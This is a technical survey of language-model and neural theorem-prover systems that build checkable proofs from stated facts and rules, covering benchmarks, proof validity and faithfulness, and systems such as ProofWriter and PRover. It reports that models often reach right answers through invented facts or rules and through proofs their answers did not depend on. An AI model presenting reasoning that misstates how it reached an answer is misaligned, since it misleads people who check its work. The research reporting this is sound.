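# Modular Step-by-Step Reasoners That Produce Checkable Proofs from Stated Premises

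## The task: proving or refuting a statement from given facts and rules

A modular step-by-step reasoner is a program that answers a question from a given list of statements by building a proof. One part chooses a few statements from the list, and another part infers a single new statement from them, which is added to the list for the next round. In most such programs, both parts are language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the statements are English sentences. The program returns its answer with the steps that led to it, so that a person or another program can check them.

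Drawing conclusions from stated knowledge is one of the oldest aims of AI. John McCarthy described a program for it, the Advice Taker, in 1959. For decades, researchers first had to write the knowledge in a formal language, which was a major obstacle. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, removed that requirement by training a language model to label statements true or false directly from facts and rules in English. The model reached 99% accuracy on their test problems but gave no proofs for its answers.

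### Facts, rules and a goal

The input consists of a theory and a goal. The theory, or rule base, is a list of facts ("Bob is rough") and if-then rules ("Rough people are big", meaning "If someone is rough, then they are big"). The goal, which some papers call the hypothesis, is the statement to prove or refute. The proof or refutation must use only the theory, not general knowledge, and the theory may well be false in the real world.

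Take three facts and four rules:

- F1: Anne is kind.
- F2: Anne is young.
- F3: Bob is rough.
- R1: Kind people are nice.
- R2: Young people are nice.
- R3: Nice and young people are quiet. (The rule covers only people who are both.)
- R4: Rough people are big.

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls the three possible answers PROVED, DISPROVED and UNKNOWN; other papers use true, false and uncertain. Here the goal "Anne is quiet" is proved. The goal "Bob is not big" is disproved, because F3 and R4 together give "Bob is big". The goal "Bob is quiet" is unknown, because R3 applies only if Bob is nice and young, and the theory contains nothing about either.

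Under a closed-world assumption, anything that does not follow from the theory counts as false, so "Bob is quiet" would be false. Under an open-world assumption, an unstated claim may still be true, so a goal that the theory neither implies nor contradicts needs the third answer. Clark and colleagues used the closed-world assumption. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes versions of its problems for both assumptions.

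An "unknown" answer is harder to justify than the other two because it has no proof tree. The only way to support it is to show that no derivation exists. This is easy in the example because exactly three new statements follow from the theory: Anne is nice, Anne is quiet, and Bob is big. Neither "Bob is quiet" nor its negation is among them. With more facts and rules, the list of consequences grows, and a program that misses one will answer "unknown" to a goal that has a proof.

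Nearly all the steps in these problems use one rule of logic, modus ponens. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) gives the rule with premises ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), and conclusion g(a). In other words, if everything that is f is also g, and a is f, then a is g. With f as "kind", g as "nice" and a as Anne, "Anne is nice" follows from R1 and F1. R3 has two conditions, so applying it to Anne requires two facts about her.

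Depth is the number of successive inference steps, also called hops, that a proof needs. "Anne is quiet" has depth 2, "Bob is big" has depth 1, and "Anne is kind" has depth 0 because it only takes a lookup. If a goal has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest one.

A distractor is a given statement that the proof does not need. F3 and R4 are distractors for "Anne is quiet". So is R2 if the proof uses R1, and R1 if it uses R2. Test designers add distractors because a model that receives only the relevant sentences can often guess the answer without planning. Distractors also make problems harder. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o problems of six to nine steps. It solved 50.0% of them with the distractors included, 57.4% with the distractors removed,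 and 62.4% when the remaining sentences were also in the order of the proof.

### Proof trees, steps and traces

Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, define the output as a tree. The goal stands at the root and given sentences stand at the leaves. In between are intermediate conclusions, which the system has to write itself. Every node that is not a leaf is one reasoning step, with its children as the premises. "Anne is quiet" has two such trees:

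```
Proof through R1

Anne is quiet
├── Anne is nice
│   ├── F1: Anne is kind
│   └── R1: Kind people are nice
├── F2: Anne is young
└── R3: Nice and young people are quiet

Proof through R2

Anne is quiet
├── Anne is nice
│   ├── F2: Anne is young
│   └── R2: Young people are nice
├── F2: Anne is young
└── R3: Nice and young people are quiet
```

Both are correct. The tree through R2 uses F2 twice and does not touch F1 at all.

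A system that works step by step produces such a tree as a sequence, and Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, give four definitions for it:

1. A *step* is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s, the selection, is a set of statements and i, the inference, is a single statement.
2. A *trace* is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where C, the context, is a set of statements (here the theory) and T is a sequence of steps.
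3. A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
4. A trace is *valid* if it is connected and, in each step, i follows logically from s.

A good trace for "Anne is quiet" has two steps:

- ⟨{F1, R1}, "Anne is nice"⟩
- ⟨{"Anne is nice", F2, R3}, "Anne is quiet"⟩

The trace is connected because F1, R1, F2 and R3 are in the theory and "Anne is nice" was inferred in the first step. It is also valid because each inference follows from its selection.

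Now a bad trace, with a single step:

- ⟨{F1, R3}, "Anne is quiet"⟩

This trace is connected, since F1 and R3 are both given. It is not valid, because "Anne is kind" and a rule about nice and young people don't imply anything about whether Anne is quiet. The final statement is still true in this theory, so the trace ends in the right answer. If R3 in that step were replaced with an invented rule, "Kind people are quiet", the inference would follow from the selection, but the trace would no longer be connected, because the theory has no such rule. Connectedness is easier to enforce than validity, since a program can look up whether a statement is on the list, while deciding whether one sentence follows from others takes some judgement of meaning.

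Validity is defined without reference to the goal, so a valid trace counts as a proof only if it also ends in the goal or its negation. For example, ⟨{F3, R4}, "Bob is big"⟩ is a valid trace but does not help prove or refute "Anne is quiet". Saparov and He call a step *misleading* if it starts from premises of the correct proof and validly draws a conclusion outside that proof.

### The test sets

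Six collections of problems recur in this field. The first four differ mainly in who or what wrote the sentences and in how strictly they define "follows from".

Clark and colleagues built the RuleTaker collection with a program. The program generates a small theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules in logic, derives all its consequences, and prints everything in English from templates, much like the Anne and Bob example. ProofWriter, from Tafjord and colleagues, reworks these problems with full proofs and adds the open-world version. Some of its depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 different proofs.

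PrOntoQA, from Saparov and He, consists of problems built from chains of statements about categories, such as "Cats are carnivores", and modus ponens is the only rule needed. Each problem has exactly one proof. Some versions use made-up categories so that a model cannot answer using facts about cats from its training.

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduces EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 trees that each show how the answer to a grade-school science question follows from simpler sentences. Three trained annotators wrote the trees by hand, taking about 20 minutes per tree. "Follows" here means what a person would typically infer, which is looser than logical entailment. Every goal has a proof, so there is nothing to refute. In the middle of the three difficulty settings, the input contains 15 to 20 distractors.

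The FOLIO dataset, introduced in *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), has 1,430 human-written conclusions paired with 487 sets of premises. Each sentence comes with a formula in first-order logic, a formal language with "for all", "there exists", "and", "or" and "not". The dataset contains no proofs. Its makers ran the formulas through an inference engine, but errors remain. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the 275 entries of the validation part by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of them and wrong answer labels in 8.4%.

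Qi and colleagues created ProverQA partly because writing such problems by hand takes a lot of work. The symbolic prover Prover9, which uses fixed rules to decide whether one formula follows from others, works out the logical structure, and a language model turns it into a story. Some distractors are about another person, while others seem relevant to the goal but do not settle whether it is true.

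| Test set | Size | Depth or steps | Answers | Reference proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | five sets of 100,000 questions | 0–5 | true, false | yes |
| ProofWriter | five sets of 100,000 questions, in each version | 0–5 | true, false; also unknown in the open-world version | all possible proofs |
| PrOntoQA | generated as needed | usually 1, 3 or 5 | true, false | one per problem |
| EntailmentBank | 1,840 trees, 5,881 steps | 1–17 | none | one tree per question |
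| FOLIO | 1,430 conclusions | up to 7 | true, false, unknown | none |
| ProverQA | 1,500 problems | 1–9, in three levels | true, false, uncertain | one per problem |

Some of these sets no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested a system that checks individual steps with Prover9. With five language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, the system's average accuracy on samples from these sets was 100% for PrOntoQA, 96.8% for ProofWriter, 88.4% for FOLIO and 78.8% for the hardest level of ProverQA. If FOLIO's labels are wrong as often elsewhere as in the audited part, a score around 90% may be close to the highest a correct reasoner could get.

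### Right answer, valid proof, faithful proof

All the scores in the last paragraph are label accuracies, which measure how often the answer is right. They don't measure whether the proof is valid or whether the answer depended on it.

Real systems have produced many right answers with invalid proofs, like the bad trace above. Kazemi and colleagues prompted PaLM 540B, a 2022 Google language model, to write a chain of thought, meaning to reason in one continuous text before answering. They checked its reasoning by hand on 50 ProofWriter problems of depth 5 that it had labelled correctly, and only 28% of the proofs were correct. The most common fault, in 48% of the cases, was made-up facts or rules, which mostly gave the model a shortcut to the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a ProofWriter problem that both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o answered correctly.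 GPT-4o's reasoning was valid, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's brought in unsupported information at two steps and contradicted the premises at a third.

A model can also give a wrong answer even though every step in its proof is correct. Canoğlu and Qara report that models asked for a proof tree often derive correct intermediate facts, stop before they reach the goal, and answer "uncertain". In the example, such a model would derive "Anne is nice" and then stop.

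A proof is faithful if the system's answer depends on it. Suppose a model has learned to answer "proved" whenever some rule ends in the property that the goal mentions. R3 ends in "quiet", so the model answers "proved" and then writes out the proof through R1. The answer is right and the proof is valid, but the answer didn't depend on the proof. The model would still answer "proved" if F1 and F2 were deleted from the theory. Creswell and Shanahan suspected this shortcut in one of the models they compared with their own, and deleting facts is one way to test for it.

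Tafjord and colleagues drew the same distinction when they criticised an earlier system, PRover, whose question-answering part did not have to agree with the proof it printed. The step-by-step version of ProofWriter derives all the consequences it can find and then looks for the goal among them, so it cannot answer "proved" without a derivation. Creswell and Shanahan use the word "faithful" more strictly, for a system whose computations mirror the definition of logical validity. In the sense used here, a faithful proof can still contain a mistake, but the mistake affects the answer, and a reader has a chance of finding it in the proof.

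### Who or what can check a proof

A human reader can check any proof, including the loose everyday inferences of EntailmentBank, where a second annotator reviewed every step. Because this is slow, Kazemi and colleagues read only 50 proofs. Readers also disagree with each other, as FOLIO's two reviewers, both trained in logic, initially did in 9.1% of cases about whether a formula was correct.

Comparing strings is fast and needs no judgement. Creswell and Shanahan could check ProofWriter traces by exact match because the sentences come from templates, so a correct inference has predictable wording. But string comparison rejects valid proofs that are missing from the reference. If the stored tree for "Anne is quiet" uses R1, the equally valid tree that uses R2 fails. Dalvi and colleagues accept this as an approximation and treat the annotators' tree, up to reordering, as the only valid one.

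A trained verifier is a model that takes the premises and conclusion of one step and returns a score for whether the conclusion follows. Yang and colleagues' verifier returns a score between 0 and 1. Such verifiers work on freely worded steps, but they are language models and can be wrong.

A symbolic prover gives a definite result on formulas. Vampire, the prover that Zheng and colleagues used, adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and searches for a contradiction; if it finds one, the conclusion follows. The result depends on which premises the prover receives. Zheng and colleagues test each statement against the whole theory, so the bad trace passes, since "Anne is quiet" does follow from the seven statements together. Canoğlu and Qara test each inference only against the statements cited for it, so the trace correctly fails.

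Something, usually another language model, must first translate the English into formulas, and the prover's result holds only for those formulas. For example, R3, "Nice and young people are quiet", can also mean that nice people are quiet and young people are quiet. If the translator picks this reading, the prover will correctly accept a step from F2 and R3 straight to "Anne is quiet", which does not follow from the rule as intended.

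## Differentiable provers: matching symbols by similarity

A symbolic prover treats two words as either the same symbol or different symbols. Given the fact "Anne is kind" and the rule "Friendly people are nice", it cannot conclude that Anne is nice, because nothing in the theory connects "kind" with "friendly". In the late 2010s, before language models could write proofs in English, several groups built provers that learn which symbols are alike. These provers are differentiable, meaning that the score of a proof changes smoothly with the numbers attached to the symbols, so the usual training methods for neural networks can adjust those numbers.

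### Unification in Prolog

The starting point was Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In its notation, `kind(ANNE)` is a fact and `nice(X) :- kind(X)` is the rule "X is nice if X is kind", where the variable X can stand for anyone. The part of a rule before `:-` is its head, and the part after it is its body.

Unification compares two expressions and looks for variable values that make them identical. Unifying `nice(ANNE)` with `nice(X)` succeeds with X = ANNE. Unifying `friendly(ANNE)` with `kind(ANNE)` fails, as does `kind(ANNE)` with `kind(BOB)`.

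Prolog works backward from the goal. It tries to unify the goal with a fact and, if that fails, with the head of each rule. When a head unifies, the conditions in that rule's body become new goals. Proving a goal takes only one rule whose conditions all hold. With the rule `nice(X) :- kind(X)`, the goal `nice(ANNE)` leads to the new goal `kind(ANNE)`, which is a fact. With `nice(X) :- friendly(X)`, the new goal is `friendly(ANNE)`, which doesn't unify with anything, so the proof fails.

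### The neural theorem prover

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, kept this procedure but changed how it compares symbols. Their neural theorem prover has a vector, or list of numbers, for every predicate (a property or relation, such as "kind") and every constant (a name, such as Anne). Prolog tests whether two symbols a and b are equal, while the neural theorem prover computes their similarity from the distance between their vectors θ_a and θ_b. Variables still take values as in Prolog, and matching a variable does not lower the proof's score.

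```
sim(a, b)    = exp(−‖θ_a − θ_b‖)
score(proof) = the smallest sim(a, b) among the matches in the proof
score(goal)  = the largest score(proof) among all proofs up to a fixed depth
```

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The full formula divides the distance by a constant, which equals 1 in Rocktäschel and Riedel's setup. The minimum replaces "and" because every match in a proof has to hold, and the maximum replaces "or" because one good proof is enough.

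For a small example, take the facts `kind(ANNE)` and `rough(BOB)` and the rule `nice(X) :- friendly(X)`. Suppose the vectors are (1.0, 0.5) for "kind", (1.0, 0.3) for "friendly", (0.4, 1.3) for "nice" and (1.0, −2.7) for "rough", and the vectors for Anne and Bob are 2 apart. The distance between "kind" and "friendly" is then 0.2, so their similarity is exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. The goal `nice(ANNE)` has four proofs:

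| Proof | Similarity of predicates | Similarity of names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| match the goal with `kind(ANNE)` | nice–kind 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| match the goal with `rough(BOB)` | nice–rough 0.02 | Anne–Bob 0.14 | 0.02 |
| use the rule, then `kind(ANNE)` | nice–nice 1, friendly–kind 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| use the rule, then `rough(BOB)` | nice–nice 1, friendly–rough 0.05 | Anne–Bob 0.14 | 0.05 |

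The third proof is the best, so the goal scores 0.82. Prolog would have rejected all four.

This 0.82 measures only how close the worst match was, not the probability that Anne is nice. It doesn't depend on the number of imperfect matches, so a proof with ten matches of 0.82 also scores 0.82, whereas multiplying the ten similarities would give 0.14. By the definitions in the previous section, the third proof is connected but not valid, because the theory does not state that kind people are friendly.

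That was acceptable for Rocktäschel and Riedel's task of filling gaps in a knowledge base. A knowledge base is a collection of facts in formal notation, usually with many true facts missing. The program has to rank the missing facts above false ones, and it may propose facts that don't strictly follow from those in the knowledge base.

### Learning vectors and rules

During training, the program hides a known fact and tries to prove it from the rest of the knowledge base. If the fact were not hidden, it would match itself perfectly and the vectors would never change. The program also tries to prove false statements, which it makes by replacing one or both names in a known fact with random ones. If p is the score of the goal, the training loss is −log p for a known fact and −log(1 − p) for a false statement. Gradient descent then changes the vectors slightly to reduce the loss.

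Suppose `nice(ANNE)` is a known fact that the program has hidden. Its score is exp(−0.2), so the loss is 0.2, which is the distance between "kind" and "friendly". The training step moves those two vectors closer together and leaves the others unchanged, because the score depends only on the worst match of the best proof. For the false statement `nice(BOB)`, the best score is 0.14, which comes from matching Bob with Anne, so the training step pushes the vectors for the two names apart.

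The same method can learn rules. A user supplies a template such as `#1(X,Y) :- #2(X,Z), #3(Z,Y)`, in which the three numbered predicates are unknown and start with random vectors. Training adjusts these vectors along with the others. Afterwards, the program replaces each unknown predicate with the known one whose vector is nearest, which gives a rule that people can read. The confidence in the rule is the lowest similarity between an unknown predicate and its replacement.

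One of the four tests in 2017 was Countries, a knowledge base of 244 countries in which the prover must work out which region a country is in. The prover found, with confidence 0.90, the rule that if X is located in Z and Z is located in Y, then X is located in Y. It also found, with confidence 0.63, the rule that a country is in the same region as its neighbour, which is often but not always true.

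The prover's scores were less impressive than the rules. Rocktäschel and Riedel compared it with ComplEx, which scores facts directly from vectors without building a proof. Countries has three versions, S1 to S3, each missing more of the helpful facts than the last. The prover scored 90.8, 87.4 and 56.7 out of 100 on them, against 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4 for ComplEx. It was clearly ahead only on S3, where an answer can take a chain of three facts. A variant trained jointly with ComplEx did better, and they reported that it beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases.

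In *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) found that an incorrect evaluation function had inflated the published results on the other three knowledge bases: Kinship (family relations), Nations (relations between countries) and UMLS (biomedical concepts). The scores were mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the position of the true fact in the program's ranking. After the correction, the plain prover's score fell from 0.60 to 0.35 on Kinship, from 0.75 to 0.61 on Nations, and from 0.88 to 0.80 on UMLS.

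### Right predictions without the right rule

Real knowledge bases do not list the true rules, so it was hard to tell whether the prover had learned them. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, therefore generated artificial data with one planted rule. They gave the prover three copies of the correct template and trained it 50 times from different starting points.

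The prover recovered the planted rule in 48% of runs when the rule had one condition and concerned properties of individuals. It succeeded in 4% of runs with two conditions and 2% with three. In the two-condition case, it could still predict facts, scoring 0.81 on a measure of how well it separated true facts from false ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

De Jong and Sha traced the failure to the maximum in the scoring formula. Only the best proof affects the training step, so the proof that scores highest at first tends to keep the highest score. If the rule in the example with Anne had started as a template with random vectors, matching "nice" directly with "kind" might have scored highest at first. Training would have pulled those two vectors together, raised the score of the direct match further, and left the rule unchanged. The prover would then treat "nice" and "kind" as near synonyms.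 Because distance is the same in both directions, it would also infer that nice people are kind, which the rule does not imply.

To address this, they included more proofs in each training step, taking the two best of every type. Direct matches form one type, and proofs through each template form another. The change raised recovery of two-condition rules about individuals from 4% to 92%. Three-condition rules remained harder to recover, at 38% with the two best proofs of each type and 64% with the three best.

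### Too many proofs

Prolog abandons a line of proof as soon as unification fails. In a neural theorem prover, unification almost never fails, because any two predicates are similar to some degree. The prover abandons a line of proof only if the expressions being matched have different numbers of arguments, the same rule would apply twice, or the proof reaches the maximum depth.

Rocktäschel and Riedel calculated how many proofs one goal has in a knowledge base with 1,000 facts and a single rule of the form `#1(X,Y) :- #2(X,Z), #3(Z,Y)`. The first condition can match any of the 1,000 facts, and each match supplies a value for Z. For each match, the second condition can again match any of the 1,000 facts, so the goal has 1,000,000 proofs through this rule. Only one of them affects the training step. A third condition would raise the number to a billion. Freebase, a large public knowledge base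 of the time, had over 637 million facts.

Greedy neural theorem provers, which Minervini and colleagues introduced in 2019, examine only the most promising facts and rules. Since similarity falls steadily with distance, the best fact for a goal is the one with the nearest vector, and standard search software can find it without scoring every fact. If one fact is enough to prove the goal, the result is the same as if every fact had been scored. For rules, the program tries only those whose heads are nearest to the goal. This heuristic can miss a better proof that begins with a poorer match.

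The greedy version could handle FB122, a set of 91,638 facts from Freebase. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.678, against 0.641 for ComplEx. The whole advantage came from test facts that logical rules can derive, where it scored 0.977 and ComplEx scored 0.887. On the remaining facts, ComplEx scored slightly higher, 0.329 against 0.313.

A year later, *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) replaced the search through a list of rules with a small network that produces rules to fit the goal. In the simplest version, the network applies three learned linear functions to the vector of the goal's predicate. One gives the head of a rule and the other two give its conditions. These conditional theorem provers needed two rules per goal on Nations, where the 2017 prover tried sixty.

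| Test | Neural theorem prover, 2017 (corrected) | Greedy, 2019 | Greedy with attention, 2019 | Conditional, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S3 (out of 100) | 56.7 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 94.8 |
| Kinship (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.35 | 0.719 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| Nations (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.61 | 0.658 | 0.645 | 0.709 |
| UMLS (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.80 | 0.841 | 0.857 | 0.852 |

"With attention" means that each unknown predicate in a template must be a weighted mixture of known predicates, which leaves fewer parameters to learn when there are few predicates.

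The conditional provers also did well on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations that tests whether a program can handle longer chains of relations than it saw in training. The training puzzles had chains of two to four relations, and the test puzzles had up to ten. Most of the neural networks in the comparison lost accuracy quickly as the chains grew. The conditional provers stayed more accurate, and people could read rules in them such as "the child of a child is a grandchild". However, their input was a labelled diagram of each family, not the story in English.

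### From symbols to sentences

*NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) applies soft matching to English text without translating it into logic. It finds the names in a sentence and treats the remaining words as a predicate. "Socrates was born in Athens" becomes the predicate "ENT1 was born in ENT2" with the arguments Socrates and Athens. A pretrained sentence encoder turns the predicate into a vector, and a small trainable network adjusts it. The similarity of two vectors is (1 + cos α)/2, where α is the angle between them.

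NLProlog scores a proof by either the minimum or the product of its similarities. It ignores matches below 0.5, and once it has found a proof, it drops every partial proof that scores lower. Dropping these can't lose a better proof, because further matches never raise a score. The search runs in an ordinary Prolog-style prover, and training uses only the best proof it returns.

Weber and colleagues tested NLProlog on questions that often require combining several documents. On four types of WikiHop question, it equalled or beat two neural question-answering models, BiDAF and FastQA. It answered 77.8% of the questions about something's country correctly, against 66.5% for the better of the two models. Some of these question sets were tiny, with only 29 questions in the smallest. On MedHop, which asks whether two drugs interact, NLProlog led on the development questions with 65.8%, but it reached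 only 29.3% on the hidden test questions, 18.5 percentage points below BiDAF.

Most of NLProlog's success did not depend on rules. Without any rules, accuracy on MedHop fell by only 1.5 points, and on two of the four WikiHop types it did not change. Without the network that adjusts the vectors of names, accuracy on MedHop fell to 37.1%. In one case, NLProlog concluded that a concert hall was in Russia by matching the hall with the city of Saint Petersburg. The answer happened to be correct, but this kind of matching also caused errors. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and a neural model got right, and found that 49% of the errors came from matching the wrong names. For example, NLProlog would pick a record label because it was from the same country as the artist.

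### What language-model provers kept and dropped

The language-model provers that followed kept the proof tree and the idea of learning which rules to try. Some also kept the weakest-link score. Yang and colleagues' 2022 system, for example, rates a conclusion by the weakest step beneath it, but scores each step with a verifier instead of a distance between vectors. Kazemi and colleagues' LAMBADA works backward from the goal like Prolog and uses a language model to do the matching. The model has already learned from ordinary text that "kind" and "friendly" are close in meaning.

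A neural theorem prover needs no example proofs, because it trains through the whole proof, using the error in the final score to directly adjust the vectors that caused it. Systems such as ProofWriter gave up this kind of training and learned from example proofs instead, which take a lot of work when people have to write them by hand, as they did for EntailmentBank. In return, every intermediate conclusion these systems produce is a sentence that a reader can check on its own.

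Several papers from 2026 return to differentiable proving, mostly for inputs other than English theories. *SoftReason* (2026) reasons over perceptual data such as images. For a rule "p₁(x, z) and p₂(z, y) imply p₃(x, y)", it combines the scores of the two conditions with a smooth version of "and", then combines the results for all possible z with a smooth version of "or". Several values of z can therefore contribute to a conclusion, whereas the 2017 prover took only the best. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) works forward from the facts and collects everything that follows. Its main result is a theorem that vectors representing given rules exactly can be constructed without training. This addresses neural theorem provers' lack of the precision that formal logic requires, a weakness that *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) also identifies. That paper's system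 keeps its language model separate from its inference engine, so inference errors cannot be used to train the language model, which the paper acknowledges as a real limitation.

*AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) uses a neural theorem prover to check plans that a language model writes for an agent. The paper describes the check as a provable guarantee that a plan is valid according to the agent's learned model of the world. That claim is too strong with soft matching, because a checker that accepted scores above 0.8 would approve "Anne is nice" in the example, whether or not kind people are friendly.

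## Generating a whole proof at once or one step at a time

A language model can write a complete proof in one pass, or it can write one step at a time, using each result as input for the next step. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried both methods, mostly on RuleTaker and ProofWriter problems.

### PRover: the proof as a graph

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) was the first system to give proofs for RuleTaker problems, and it does so without generating text. An encoder (a language model that turns text into vectors) processes the theory and the goal once, and three small classifiers use its vectors. One predicts the answer, one predicts which facts and rules belong to the proof, and one assigns a probability to each possible edge between two of them.

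For "Anne is quiet", the correct nodes are F1, F2, R1 and R3, and the correct edges are F1→R1, R1→R3 and F2→R3. An edge between two rules means the conclusion of the first satisfies a condition of the second. PRover's proof does not include that intermediate conclusion, which here is "Anne is nice".

Because the classifier judges every edge separately, the likeliest edges may not fit together. PRover therefore chooses them jointly by integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under constraints. If φ is the probability of an edge, and e is 1 if PRover keeps the edge and 0 if not, the problem is:

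```
maximize    the sum of φ·e + (1 − φ)·(1 − e) over all possible edges
subject to  edges join only chosen nodes
            no edge leads into a fact
            the graph is connected
```

Suppose φ is 0.9 for F1→R1 and F2→R3, 0.4 for R1→R3, and 0.1 for every other edge. If PRover judged each edge separately, it would keep only the first two, leaving two unconnected pieces. The last constraint forces it to add another edge. Adding R1→R3 lowers the sum by 0.2 and adding any other edge lowers it by 0.8, so PRover adds R1→R3 and gets the correct proof.

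These constraints ensure that a graph is well formed, but not that it is valid. For example, the bad trace from the first section, a graph with the single edge F1→R3, satisfies all of them.

On problems of depth 0 to 5, PRover gave the right answer 99.3% of the time and a correct proof 87.1% of the time. At depth 5, it still gave the right answer 99.3% of the time, but only 65.1% of its proofs were correct. It typically found six of the seven edges in a depth-5 proof, and one wrong edge makes the whole proof incorrect. Answer accuracy stayed the same because a separate classifier produced the answers. Without constraints during training or afterwards, 81.9% of proofs were correct. Most of the improvement came from ruling out impossible edges during training, and the connectivity constraint mattered in only 57 of about 20,000 cases. A successor, *multiPRover* (2021), generates several proofs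 for one goal.

### The whole tree as one string

Later systems used T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another. EntailmentWriter, which Dalvi and colleagues built for EntailmentBank, writes the whole tree as a string, starting from the leaves. If F1 to F3 are sent1 to sent3, and R1 to R4 are sent4 to sent7, the string for "Anne is quiet" is:

```
sent1 & sent4 -> int1: Anne is nice; int1 & sent2 & sent6 -> hypot
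```

Here `&` means "and", `->` means "entails", `int1` is the first intermediate conclusion, and `hypot` is the goal. Unlike PRover, EntailmentWriter has to put each intermediate conclusion into words.

The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reproduced the annotators' tree exactly for 35.3% of test questions when it received only the sentences it needed, and for 25.6% when it also received distractors. With distractors, it matched 79.3% of one-step trees, 17.9% of two-step trees, and none of the 51 trees with six or more steps. Exact matching rejects some valid trees. When Dalvi and colleagues checked by hand 50 of the trees written without distractors, they accepted 58%.

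ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, has a one-pass version that works in much the same way. Its output string starts with the answer, followed by the last step of the proof and then the steps that support that step, so the model commits to an answer before it writes any of the proof.

### ProofWriter's iterative version

The iterative version of ProofWriter gives the model only the theory, without the goal. The model writes one new conclusion, along with the rule and facts used to derive it. The program adds the conclusion to the theory and calls the model again, until the model returns "None".

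To train it, Tafjord and colleagues split each theory's consequences into single steps. A theory C with consequences I₁, I₂ and I₃ gives four training examples:

- C → I₁
- C and I₁ → I₂
- C, I₁ and I₂ → I₃
- C, I₁, I₂ and I₃ → "None"

The order is random, except that a conclusion must come after any others it depends on. On the theory about Anne and Bob, a run could go like this:

| Call | Statements in the input | New conclusion | Premises |
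|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Bob is big | F3, R4 |
| 2 | 8 | Anne is nice | F1, R1 |
| 3 | 9 | Anne is quiet | "Anne is nice", F2, R3 |
| 4 | 10 | None | |

The program then searches the conclusions for the goal. It finds "Anne is quiet" and joins the second and third steps into a proof tree. The model generates steps without the goal as input, so it also produced "Bob is big", which this proof doesn't need. The same four calls would also answer any other question about the theory.

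### Proofs deeper than those in training

The two versions differed most on proofs deeper than any they had trained on. Tafjord and colleagues trained both on questions of depth 3 or less and tested them on questions up to depth 5. These are the shares of correct proofs:

| Depth | One pass, closed world | Iterative, closed world | One pass, open world | Iterative, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
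| 3 | 93.4% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 69.9% | 88.9% | 71.4% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 87.8% | 35.1% | 86.4% |

The one-pass version could write deep proofs when its training included them. After training on questions up to depth 5, it got 89.3% of the depth-5 proofs right in the closed-world problems and 91.4% in the open-world ones. Without that training, even a much larger one-pass model did worse than the iterative version. The iterative version with 770 million parameters got 85.4% of the closed-world depth-5 proofs right, about three times the share of the one-pass version with 11 billion.

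The comparison slightly favours the iterative version because that version trained on all the consequences of the training theories. Some of these consequences are as deep as 7, while the questions about the theories stop at depth 3.

However, the table makes the one-pass version look better than it is, because the proof score ignores the wording of intermediate conclusions. Tafjord and colleagues split the one-pass proofs into steps and used the same model to check whether each conclusion followed from the premises cited for it. Only 13.8% of the closed-world depth-5 problems had a correct proof in which every step passed, about half of the 27.4% in the table.

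The iterative version also did better on unfamiliar rules. On hand-written theories about birds and electric circuits, which none of the systems had trained on, it got 97.0% of proofs right, compared with 84.5% for the one-pass version and 80.5% for PRover.

Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, that models that write a whole proof in one pass do not generalize well to new proof lengths. They trained small models on CLUTRR family puzzles with two, four or six relations. The models struggled to write valid proofs for any other number, including three and five. On the simply worded puzzles, models that gave only an answer tended to be more accurate than models that wrote a proof first.

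Working in steps helped less on the human-written trees of EntailmentBank. Yang and colleagues ran both methods in the same code, with distractors and a T5 model of about 740 million parameters. The stepwise method reproduced 31.8% of trees and took 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 27.1% and 1.9 seconds for the one-pass method. Their one-pass method scored 6.2 points higher than the published EntailmentWriter of the same size, so implementation details mattered at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

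### Why single steps carry over to deeper proofs

A one-pass model has to write a deeper proof as a single string longer than any in its training data. Gontier and colleagues suspected that the model relies on the position of items in the text. Even when they supplied the correct proof, which contains the answer, the models got worse at copying the answer from it as the puzzles grew. An iterative model avoids this problem because each call only has to apply one rule once. A deeper proof takes more calls, with a slightly longer list of statements each time.

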